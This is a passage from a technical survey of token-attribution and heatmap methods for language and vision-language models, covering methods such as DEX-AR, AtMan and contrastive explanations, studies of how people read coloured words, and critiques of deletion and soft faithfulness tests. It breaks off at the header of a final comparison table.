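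DeltaTrace also works on hybrid models, because Liang and colleagues derived a rule for the running memory in linear attention layers, where methods based on attention maps fail. On Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model, it had a lower RISE score than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks. For questions that require several facts, it ranked all the supporting sentences within the top 30% of the text in 95.8% of cases, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace.

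### DEX-AR: which words in an answer depend on an image

When a vision-language model describes a photograph, only some of its words depend on the picture. In "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", the words "woman", "floral" and "dress" refer to visible things, while "the" and "is" mostly follow from grammar. Adding up the image heatmaps of all the words would mix useful maps with noise. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) weights each word by how much it depends on the image.

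The models they tested include LLaVA, which converts an image into a series of visual tokens and puts them in front of the text. For each generated token, DEX-AR works as follows:

1. After every layer, apply the model's output head to the hidden state at the last position and take the logit of the generated token. This is the logit lens.
2. Compute the gradient of that logit with respect to the same layer's attention weights, and keep the row for the last position.
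3. Give each head a weight equal to its largest gradient at a visual token minus its largest gradient at a text token, or zero if the result is negative.
4. Multiply the gradients at the visual tokens by the head's weight and add up all heads and layers.

The attention weights themselves don't appear in the result, as in LeGrad, the same group's earlier method for Vision Transformers. To combine the heatmaps $E^{(t)}$ of all the generated tokens, DEX-AR uses the same comparison again:

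$$\delta_t=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max G_{\text{image}}-\max G_{\text{text}}\big), \qquad E=\sum_t \delta_t\,E^{(t)}$$

Each maximum is taken over all heads and layers. If the largest gradients for "dress" are 0.9 at a visual token and 0.4 at a text token, the word's heatmap gets a weight of 0.5. If those for "is" are 0.2 and 0.6, its heatmap gets a weight of zero.

To test this, Bousselham and colleagues built answers from templates such as "I see a … as well as a …", so they knew which words were filler. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of the heatmap that fell on the right objects rose from 45% without filtering to 63% with the head weights and 95% with both head and token weights. The token weights alone reached 93%, so they account for most of the improvement. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the weight on content words with the weight on filler, rose from 9.16 to 96.12. Real answers are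 less tidy than these templates, and many words depend on both the image and the text.

DEX-AR also did well on ordinary photographs with LLaVA-1.5, where the overlap between its heatmaps and labelled objects was 36.3%, compared with 28.9% for a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies each visual token's hidden state by its own gradient. Replacing the intermediate logits with the final one lowered DEX-AR's overlap to 33.1%. DEX-AR took 0.71 seconds per image, about as long as Grad-CAM, while gradient-weighted rollout took 6.2 seconds. But on PaliGemma, another vision-language model, 20.4% of DEX-AR's heatmap lay on the objects, compared with 27.0% for Grad-CAM.

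The token weights have a drawback in longer answers, because DEX-AR counts the model's own earlier words as text. If a model writes "dog" and later "tail", the second word may depend mainly on the first. DEX-AR would then give the heatmap for "tail" a low weight, even though the image led the model to write "dog".

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, address this with VTRACE, which adds up all the paths through the generated text. In one photograph, an officer's cap influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Of the 176 image patches, the relevant one ranked 164th by direct attribution, 51st along the strongest path and 2nd with VTRACE.

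The formula is nearly the same as in CAGE. VTRACE divides the whole matrix by its largest entry, to give $\widehat W$, and multiplies by a factor γ for every step:

$$R=\gamma\widehat W+\gamma^2\widehat W^2+\dots=(I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1}-I$$

This would be the CAGE formula if γ were 1 and each row summed to 1. VTRACE doesn't normalize the rows, so γ determines how much long paths count.

VTRACE also corrects for existing methods' tendency to rank text above image patches. It masks the image, the text and then both, and records how far the response's log-probability falls each time. Suppose the drops are 4, 10 and 12. The image's share is the average of the drop from masking it alone and the extra drop from masking it after the text, (4 + 2)/2 = 3. The text's share, calculated the same way, is (10 + 8)/2 = 9. VTRACE then rescales the patch scores so that their total is a third of the text's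 total. This changes how patches rank against words but not how they rank against each other. On six visual reasoning benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues report an average deletion score 18% lower (lower is better) when they ranked image and text tokens together.

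## Why token heatmaps are hard to read, and what has been tried

A Grad-CAM heatmap on a photograph usually covers a connected region, and the viewer can see which object lies under it. But the words that determine how a model classifies a film review may be several sentences apart, and the tokenizer may have split some of them. Even if every token's score is accurate, the reader has to work out what the colours mean together.

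### From word pieces to words and sentences

The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* shows "Is this the Krusty Krab?" split into eight tokens, including "Kr", "usty" and "ab". With a six-token answer, there are 48 scores to display, one for each pair of input and output tokens. A colour on "usty" means little by itself, so many displays combine the pieces into one score per word.

The rule for combining subword scores into a word score can change how words rank. Suppose a review contains "dull" and "slow", which are single tokens, and "unwatchable", which the tokenizer splits into "un", "watch" and "able", with scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2.

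| Rule | unwatchable | dull | slow | Rank of "unwatchable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 3 |

For gradient × input, summing the scores of a word's pieces is the consistent choice. Each score is a linear estimate of the effect of setting one piece's embedding to zero, and the linear estimate for setting them all to zero is the sum of those scores. Integrated gradients scores are also meant to be added. Gradient norms are never negative, so adding them favours words with many pieces, such as rare names. Taking the maximum can hide opposing evidence. For example, if two pieces score 0.3 and −0.5, the word gets 0.3.

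Methods that change the input can avoid the problem by treating a word or name as one unit. In an example the blog post takes from the software library Captum, "Palm Coast" consists of three tokens but gets a single score. Captum can also replace a place name with another instead of deleting it. This keeps the sentence plausible but changes what the score measures, which is now how much it matters that the text names this place rather than another.

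A heatmap can also show scores for larger units of text. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds up token scores to score words, sentences and whole components of a prompt. *AtMan* includes a version that splits the text at common delimiters and scores each chunk as a whole, which also requires fewer runs of the model. But a high score for a paragraph doesn't show which of its words mattered.

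Limited evidence suggests that importance scores match human judgement better for phrases than for words. For *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024), the two authors labelled the sentiment of words and phrases in 30 examples. The rank correlation between one author's labels and the model's importance scores was 0.31 for words and 0.66 for phrases. Removing a single word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which probably adds noise to the word scores. But the paper draws no conclusion from the phrase result, because it was hard to decide which phrases should count as important. The comparison also measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

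### Words that matter together

Grouping neighbouring tokens doesn't solve the problem that meaning can depend on a combination of tokens. In Huang and Chan's example review, "very little positive" is evidence for a negative label, while "positive" alone would be evidence against it.

A small calculation shows what happens when single-token scores must represent such a phrase. We treat "very little" as one unit and assume that the logit for "negative" depends on which parts of the phrase are present.

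| Text kept | Logit for "negative" |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 |
| "very little" | 0.5 |
| "positive" | −2.0 |
| "very little positive" | 1.5 |

Deleting "very little" from the full phrase lowers the logit by 3.5, and deleting "positive" lowers it by 1. These effects sum to 4.5, but deleting the whole phrase lowers the logit by only 1.5. Shapley scores, which average each part's effect over the possible orders of adding the parts, are 2 for "very little" and −0.5 for "positive". They sum to the correct 1.5, but a heatmap would show "positive" as evidence against the label, although it supports the label in this phrase.

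A display of interactions adds a score for the pair:

$$I = f(\text{both})-f(\text{very little})-f(\text{positive})+f(\text{neither}) = 1.5-0.5+2+0 = 3$$

The reader can now see that "positive" counts against the label by itself (−2) and that the combination more than reverses this (+3).

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes explanations that highlight single tokens from those that score pairs of tokens or pairs of longer spans. Token pairs form a matrix that quickly becomes too large to read. A text of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs. A pair may also make little sense without the words around it. A 2023 method addresses this by treating the token interactions as a graph and using a clustering algorithm to find pairs of spans that interact strongly. In fact-checking, for example, a span pair can link part of a claim to part of the evidence.

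*JoPA* (2024) instead looks for a set of prompt tokens that jointly explain the model's response. In one example with Llama 2, the set included both halves of "whether … or", which the paper connects to "vs." in the output. Listing the tokens as a set shows that they belong to the explanation together, but not how they combine.

### Tokens that attract attention but carry little content

Many decoder-only models place a special beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, before the text. It has no content, yet it often receives more attention than any word. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the highest attention in 98% of heads. The survey defines an attention sink as a token that receives heavy attention but carries little information. In older encoder models, [CLS] and [SEP] are often attention sinks.

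*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found strong attention sinks in 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B and explains them as a way to limit mixing between tokens. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a token with a very short value vector, the head adds little to the hidden state. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation by removing single heads. In deeper layers, removing heads that attended more strongly to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token tended to reduce accuracy less on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

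A heatmap of raw attention would therefore colour BOS most strongly, largely because of heads that contribute little. Weighting attention by gradients accounts for the length and direction of the value vector, which should lower the score of BOS. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) left BOS out when computing gradient × input scores for individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

Whether to leave BOS out depends on the question. In a decoder-only model, the first token can't attend to later ones, so its hidden states are the same whatever text follows. Its score doesn't show what distinguishes one review from another, but the model may still need the token. *What Layers When* (2025) trained gates that control how much each token uses each attention and feed-forward block. BOS had the highest average gate value, about 0.01 above the next token, while the gaps between the following tokens were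 below 0.001. Punctuation also had higher gate values.

Leaving out BOS can greatly change the colours of the other tokens in a heatmap. Suppose BOS scores 0.80, "not" 0.12 and "dull" 0.08, and the display divides each score by the highest. Leaving out BOS raises "not" from 15% to 100% of the full colour, and "dull" from 10% to 67%. A display that leaves out special tokens should therefore show how much of the total score they received.

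*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes the beginning-of-text token and chat-format markers for Llama models, but keeps punctuation and common function words because they may reflect the model's learned reasoning. This distinction is sensible because a full stop's hidden state can contain information from the whole sentence before it, so its score in methods based on hidden states or attention may come from that sentence.

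### How AtMan deals with redundant words

If a text calls a film both "dull" and "boring", the two words may be redundant evidence for the model. Suppose either word alone raises the logit for "negative" by 3, and both together also raise it by 3. Deleting one word then changes nothing, so a method that deletes one token at a time scores both zero. Local gradients can have the same problem because the logit is saturated. Shapley scores would give each word 1.5.

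*AtMan* addresses redundancy by suppressing similar tokens together. Its basic version, for single tokens, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the text and record the cross-entropy of the target, which is the negative log-probability of the output being explained.
2. Choose a token and multiply all attention scores for that token, before the softmax, by 1 − *f*. The paper uses *f* = 0.9, so each score shrinks to a tenth.
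3. Run the model again and take the increase in cross-entropy as the token's score.
4. Repeat this for every token.

For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target "fries", the cross-entropy was initially 1.72. Suppressing "burgers" gave the highest score, 14.2.

The version for redundant tokens first computes the cosine similarity $s_{ik}$ between the embeddings of every two tokens *i* and *k*. When it suppresses token *i*, it also multiplies the attention scores of each similar token *k* by

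$$1-f\,s_{ik}\quad\text{if } s_{ik}\ge 0.7$$

and leaves all other tokens unchanged. If "boring" had a similarity of 0.8 to "dull", suppressing "dull" would multiply the scores of "boring" by 0.28. The output can now change, and "dull" gets credit for evidence that it shares with "boring".

But words with similar embeddings can play different roles. In models such as Llama, where repeated words have identical embeddings, AtMan would always suppress both uses of "good" in "a good cast but not a good film" together and give them the same score. Words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts.

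The multiplication can also increase a token's attention weight instead of reducing it, because attention scores can be negative before the softmax, and shrinking a negative score moves it towards zero. For example, shrinking a score of −2 to −0.2 raises the token's factor in the softmax from about 0.14 to 0.82.

On SQuAD, AtMan had a mean average precision of 73.7, just ahead of Chefer and colleagues' Transformer attribution at 72.7. Gradient × input scored 51.7 and integrated gradients 49.5. The test checks whether the highlighted text matches the marked answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of suppressing similar tokens together. The case for joint suppression is stronger for images, where one object often covers many patches. On images, AtMan scored 65.5 and the best gradient method scored 60.5.

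AtMan also uses little more memory than an ordinary run of the model, whereas the gradient method it was compared with needed more than twice as much. AtMan takes longer, though, because it needs one run per token unless the user groups tokens into chunks.

### Why this token rather than another

A language model chooses each token from a large vocabulary, but an ordinary heatmap doesn't show why it chose one token over another. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, but not why the verb is "barking".

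A contrastive explanation replaces the logit $y^t$ of the target token with its difference from the logit $y^f$ of an alternative, called the foil. For gradient × input, this gives

$$s_i=e_i\cdot\nabla_{e_i}(y^t-y^f)=s_i^t-s_i^f$$

The contrastive score is simply the token's score for the target minus its score for the foil. With invented numbers for three words of the prompt, the subtraction looks like this:

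| Score for | stop | dog | from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "barking" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| "crying" | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| "walking" | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| "barking" rather than "crying" | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| "barking" rather than "walking" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

"From" supports "barking", "crying" and "walking" about equally, so it almost disappears from the contrastive maps. "Dog" separates "barking" from "crying", and "stop" separates "barking" from "walking", as in Yin and Neubig's example. The logit difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a difference of 2 means the target is about 7.4 times as likely as the foil.

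Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" explains why "themselves" is right and "herself" is wrong. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally matched these explanatory words better than ordinary scores, which didn't always do better than random ones. The advantage tended to be larger when the explanatory word was further from the prediction. This test assumes that the models rely on the grammatically relevant word, which they may not always do.

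The user has to choose the foil, and a poor choice gives an uninformative map. Yin and Neubig computed maps for common target words against 10,000 foils, then grouped the foils that gave similar maps. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". A user could explain the model's choice of gender with one foil from this group instead of checking each word.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had already applied contrastive explanations to text classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. They projected a classifier's internal representation so that only the features separating two labels remained. For model failures like those in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, the correct token is an obvious foil to compare with the model's incorrect output.

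### Colour scales and cut-offs

The same scores can look quite different depending on how they are displayed. Suppose a ten-token sentence has scores of 0.50 for "dull", 0.48 for "slow", 0.10 for "plot" and nearly zero for the rest. The table shows how strongly four displays would colour these words.

| Display | dull | slow | plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the highest score | 100% | 96% | 20% |
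| Divide, then square | 100% | 92% | 4% |
| Divide, then take the square root | 100% | 98% | 45% |
| Show only the top 10% of tokens | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first three displays keep the ranking but make the map look sparser or denser. The cut-off hides "slow", although it scores almost the same as "dull". A 10% cut-off also shows more text in longer inputs, from one word in this sentence to 100 tokens in a 1,000-token review.

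A heatmap of signed scores can mislead if it sets the lowest score to 0% and the highest to 100%. Scores of −0.4, 0 and 0.6 become 0%, 40% and 100%, so the word that counts against the output looks irrelevant and the word that scored zero looks fairly important. A better scale shows zero as white and uses one colour for positive scores and another for negative ones, with equal strength for scores of equal size.

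Huang and Chan mark only the top 10% of tokens in their examples, for readability. Grad-ELLM's scores are dense by default, so the cut-off hides this density, one of the method's main features. Huang and Chan acknowledge that without large user studies it is hard to tell whether dense or sparse maps are easier to interpret. A reader comparing two methods should at least see both with the same scale and cut-off, along with the numerical scores.

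### How people read coloured words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people perceive the importance that the colours are meant to convey. They showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews. The words had red backgrounds whose strength supposedly showed their importance to a model that judged sentiment. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

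The scores were random, so a word's meaning had no connection with its colour. Schuff and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings to separate the effect of colour from other influences. Colour had by far the strongest effect, but it was not the only one:

- Longer words got higher ratings up to about eight characters, perhaps because they have a larger coloured area. Beyond that length, ratings fell again.
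- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Words with a strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings than their colour justified.
- Ratings also depended on how a word's colour ranked within the sentence, and they rose over the course of the experiment.

Participants' comments help explain some of these effects. One gave a red full stop a rating of only 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. Others compared shades within the sentence or took a very pale colour for no colour at all. Readers may therefore think the model ignored a pale word.

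Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who rated words in a fact-checking task. The effects of colour, word length, sentence length and time appeared again, but the effect of colour rank did not. A third study, with 60 participants and 9,000 ratings, used real integrated gradients scores. Word length and colour rank affected the ratings, but sentence length and time had no significant effect. Word length was the only distortion that appeared in all three studies.

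The third study also compared ordinary heatmaps with two alternatives. One placed a bar for each word in a separate area, which removed the effect of word length because longer words no longer had a larger coloured surface. The other adjusted the colours to compensate for the biases predicted from the first study. This removed the change in ratings over time but introduced a different bias for word length. Most of the other distortions remained with both. Bars are worth considering for a short sentence, but they would take up a lot of space in a long document.

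Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, studied how the colour of one word affects the perceived importance of the next, such as whether a strong colour on "New" makes "York" seem more important in "New York". They used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a fact-checking task. They showed random scores to 64 participants in one experiment and SHAP values, which estimate Shapley scores, to 36 in another. They divided all SHAP values by the largest one in the data, so the same shade meant the same score in every sentence.

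With random scores, a strongly coloured word on the left raised the importance rating of a moderately coloured word in the same phrase, while neighbours outside the phrase made the word seem less important by comparison. With SHAP values, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead. Neighbours thus seem to influence ratings, but the direction is hard to predict, and a word's own colour had a much larger effect. The study questions whether heatmaps should keep showing importance word by word, which is another argument for scoring phrases.

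Yin and Neubig measured whether explanations helped people predict what a model would do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and had to choose the one GPT-2 preferred. They gave 4,000 answers, some after seeing an explanation and some without one. GPT-2 was right in half of the cases.

| Explanation shown | All answers | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
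|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Token erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive token erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

Contrastive maps helped slightly more than ordinary ones, and Yin and Neubig report that the difference was statistically significant. But random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so even with the best explanations, participants stayed close to chance when GPT-2 was wrong, which is when a developer would most need an explanation. Participants also saw a map of the choice they had to predict, so the study doesn't show that heatmaps help people predict a model's behaviour on new texts.

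All of these studies used much simpler material than a current model's prompt and answer. The English sentences in the first study by Schuff and colleagues had at most 11 tokens. People reading a thousand coloured tokens, or a separate map for each answer token, may rely even more on the strongest colours and on their own idea of what should matter.

### VISTA: a heatmap without the language model

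Because readers tend to add their own judgement of what matters, a heatmap can look convincing without containing any information about the model. Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, propose a fast way to visualize token importance that never runs the language model. They look up each word of the prompt in GloVe, an older table of word vectors with 50 coordinates in their version, and add the vectors to get a single vector *E* for the prompt. Then they remove one word at a time and compute three scores:

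- The angular score measures how far the direction of *E* changes.
- The magnitude score measures how much its length changes.
- The dimensional score looks at the removed word's individual coordinates and gives more weight to those with the opposite sign to *E*.

VISTA multiplies the three scores to get each word's importance. This takes very little computation and needs no access to a model's internals. But the result is the same for every language model and every answer. It also ignores word order, so each word in "the dog bit the man" has the same score as it does in "the man bit the dog".

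Multiplying the scores also works against one of the method's stated aims. Ahmed and colleagues say the dimensional score ensures that "not" receives enough weight even if its other two scores are low. But if those two scores are 0.05 each and the dimensional score is 15, the product is only about 0.04, compared with 10.60 for "AI" in their example.

The numbers in that example can't come from the formulas. An angular score above 0.5 means that removing the word turns *E* by more than 90 degrees, which requires the dot product of the word's vector with *E* to be larger than $\lVert E\rVert^2$. Five of the seven words have such scores. But the word vectors add up to *E*, so the seven dot products must add up to $\lVert E\rVert^2$. The other two dot products would therefore have to add up to a large negative number, but their published scores imply that both are positive.

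An optional extension trains a second statistical model to predict each word's rank from the three scores and the word's position in the prompt. This model learns from VISTA's own ranks, so it can't correct VISTA's mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that adding fixed word vectors ignores context and interactions between words. They report no experiments comparing the scores with a language model's behaviour.

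## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the model

VISTA's heatmap can't reflect a language model, because the method never runs one. For methods that use a model's gradients or attention, researchers usually rely on deletion tests and similar tests, but these often rank different methods first.

### Removing words and keeping words

Suppose a classifier gives "a dull slow film" a probability of 0.90 for "negative", and a heatmap ranks "dull" first, then "slow", "film" and "a". The table shows invented probabilities for "negative" when the top-ranked words are removed and when only those words are kept.

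| Top-ranked words | Text without them | Only these words |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| dull | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| dull, slow | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| dull, slow, film | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| all four | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after removing the top-ranked words, and sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else. With *x* as the full text and *e* as the top-ranked words,

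$$\mathrm{Comp}=p(x)-p(x\setminus e),\qquad \mathrm{Suff}=p(x)-p(e)$$

For "dull" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.20 and sufficiency is 0.05. For "dull" and "slow" together, they are 0.45 and −0.02. A good heatmap has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. These goals can conflict. If a long review condemns the film in ten places, highlighting one of them may be enough for low sufficiency, but high comprehensiveness requires highlighting all ten.

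Deletion and insertion tests use a whole column instead of one row. Deletion removes the words in order of their scores and takes the average height of the resulting curve, here 0.59. Insertion starts with an empty text and adds the words in the same order, which gives 0.84. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Huang and Chan's versions count label flips, so a high deletion score and a low insertion score are better.

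All four measures depend only on the order of the scores, while infidelity also tests their size. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines infidelity as the average squared difference between the change predicted by the scores and the actual change. If "dull" scores 0.25 and "slow" scores 0.15, removing both should lower the probability by 0.40. It actually falls by 0.45, so the squared difference is 0.0025.

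### The objection to cut-up texts

A review with half its words missing is unlike anything in a classifier's training data, so earlier critics argued that one can't tell whether the model lost confidence because information was missing or because the text looked strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument too weak, because replacing the words did change the given trained model's output, whatever the reason. They object instead that the model's output on such texts depends partly on its random starting weights and training settings, which nobody expects a heatmap to show.

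They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with [MASK] always produces the same input, and no training example taught the model how to classify that input. Suppose two training runs both give "dull" a probability of 0.9 for "negative", but one gives [MASK] 0.8 and the other 0.3. The importance of "dull" is then 0.1 in one model and 0.6 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

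To fix this, they add a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed and give it the same label. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average and raised it by up to 22.9 points on incomplete ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best comprehensiveness that a random search could find fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Much of the effect measured on the ordinary models therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar inputs.

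The random search tried up to 1,000 random sets of tokens for each text and kept the best one. On the ordinary BoolQ models, integrated gradients reached a comprehensiveness of only 16.8. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many copies of a text with parts removed, did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. These results show that a high score can come from finding deletions that disrupt the model's output. They don't make random search a more faithful explanation, since it optimizes the test score directly.

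*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the same condition to language models, treating masking as a valid test only if the model was trained on masked contexts. Retraining a large model this way would be expensive, and the heatmaps would then explain the retrained model rather than the original. General language models are trained on many fragments and broken sentences, so cut-up text may differ less from their training data than from that of a classifier trained on complete reviews, but the studies here did not measure this.

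### Soft tests

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to avoid the problem by removing only part of each token. Their soft sufficiency test keeps each coordinate of a token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and sets the others to zero. If a token has a score of 0.8 and its embedding has 768 coordinates, the test keeps about 614 of them. The soft comprehensiveness test uses one minus the score as the probability, so it keeps about 154. Neither test requires choosing how many top-ranked tokens to remove.

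To compare the tests, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each one scored a real attribution method above random scores on BERT-style models. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time and soft sufficiency 46.2%, against 39.4% and 34.9% for the ordinary versions. The soft tests did better, but chance would give 50% if there were no ties. Either the tests can't reliably distinguish faithful scores from random ones, or the attribution methods were often no better than random.

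*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) brought the soft tests to models that generate text. In the version that Huang and Chan use, the tests compare the model's whole next-token distribution before and after the change. They measure the difference with the Hellinger distance *H*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $H_0$ be the distance after blanking every embedding, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance after keeping tokens according to their scores, and $H_{\text{remove}}$ the distance after removing them according to their scores. Then

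$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,H_0-H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

NS stands for normalized sufficiency and NC for normalized comprehensiveness. Higher scores are better for both, whereas lower scores are better for the original sufficiency measure. If the three distances are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, Soft-NS is 0.75 and Soft-NC is 0.5.

This version is less soft than the one by Zhao and Aletras. It randomly keeps each token's whole embedding or replaces it with zeros, so every altered text still lacks complete words, and only the average over many samples is gradual. The zeros are also a concern. When Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with [MASK]. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered embeddings may still differ from natural text.

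### How larger scores keep more words

The soft tests treat each score as a probability, so the sufficiency test keeps more of the text when a method's scores are larger. If a method gave every token a score of 1, the sufficiency test would keep the whole text and the comprehensiveness test would blank all of it. Both measures would then equal 1, even though the heatmap would not distinguish between tokens.

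Huang and Chan found this bias when they ran the uncorrected tests on Llama-3.1-8B with IMDb film reviews. DeepLIFT, one of the methods they compared, scores tokens by how much the network's activations differ from those for a blank reference input.

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
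| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

The sufficiency results almost exactly follow the number of words kept, and random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM. The evidence is weaker for comprehensiveness, where random scores removed the most words but did no better than integrated gradients.

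The bias casts doubt on earlier results, including those for HETA. Pramanik and colleagues reported that HETA scored several times higher than competing methods on Soft-NC and Soft-NS, but they used both metrics without this correction. Some of their numbers also don't fit the formula above. For example, they report a Soft-NC of −1.48 for attention rollout on Llama-3.1-70B, but a ratio of two distances can't be negative. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with Huang and Chan's.

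### Giving every method the same number of words

The correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target share π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where *m* is the number of tokens. Suppose two methods score the text "dull slow film", and the target is to keep half of it.

| | dull | slow | film | Expected words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
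| Method A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| Method B | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| Method B with α = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.50 |

Method A already averages 0.5, so its power is 1. Method B needs a power of 0.5, which is a square root. Both methods now keep 1.5 words on average, so the comparison depends on which words they keep. For comprehensiveness, method B's words survive with probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.80.

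Huang and Chan repeat this for target shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS.

Raising the scores to a power preserves their order but changes their proportions. Method B originally scored "dull" about five times as high as "slow", but only 2.25 times as high after the correction. The corrected test therefore provides little evidence about whether the sizes of the original scores were right. Scores of exactly zero stay at zero whatever the power. If ReLU has set 40% of the scores to zero, the average can't rise above 0.6 without another rule.

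### The corrected results

On Llama-3.1-8B, Grad-ELLM has the highest average comprehensiveness over five datasets: IMDb and SST-2 (film reviews), TellMeWhy (answering questions about stories), WikiBio (continuing biographies) and BoolQ. The last column of the table leaves out BoolQ.

| Method | π-Soft-NC, all five datasets | Without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.550 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.552 |
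| Gradient × input | 0.878 | 0.549 |
| Plain gradient | 0.878 | 0.543 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.864 | 0.542 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.502 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.768 | 0.567 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.568 |
| ReAGent | 0.761 | 0.476 |

Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops to fourth place, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. It scores 2.398 on BoolQ and between 0.315 and 0.797 on the other datasets, so BoolQ dominates its average. A value above 1 means removing the highlighted words changed the output more than blanking the entire input. This can happen when the model's answer to a blank input resembles its original answer, which makes the score's denominator small. Even random scores reached 1.888 on BoolQ, higher than attention or Value Zeroing.

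Grad-ELLM also leads on Mistral-7B, with 0.520 against 0.517 for DeepLIFT and 0.499 for random scores. On SST-2, random scores beat every method on Mistral-7B. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan tried five settings for the number of layers in Grad-ELLM and kept the one that did best on these measures. This tuning could easily produce such small leads.

Results for the larger Llama-3.1-70B follow the same pattern. On comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.420 and attention 0.416, but when BoolQ is excluded, attention was ahead, 0.402 to 0.392. Random scores averaged 0.377, better than DeepLIFT, gradient × input and integrated gradients. On sufficiency, attention was best at 0.619, compared with 0.593 for Grad-ELLM and 0.510 for random scores.

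Huang and Chan also ran the test with fixed attention, reusing the original text's attention maps for the altered texts. Blanking a word then removes what it supplies to other positions but can't change where those positions attend. Here, Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine in comprehensiveness on Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.500 against 0.532 for Value Zeroing. It still led on Mistral with 0.664, but mostly because of SST-2, where random scores also exceeded 1. Without SST-2, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.56 and attention 0.58.

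The best method changes from test to test:

| Test | Best on Llama-3.1-8B | Best on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
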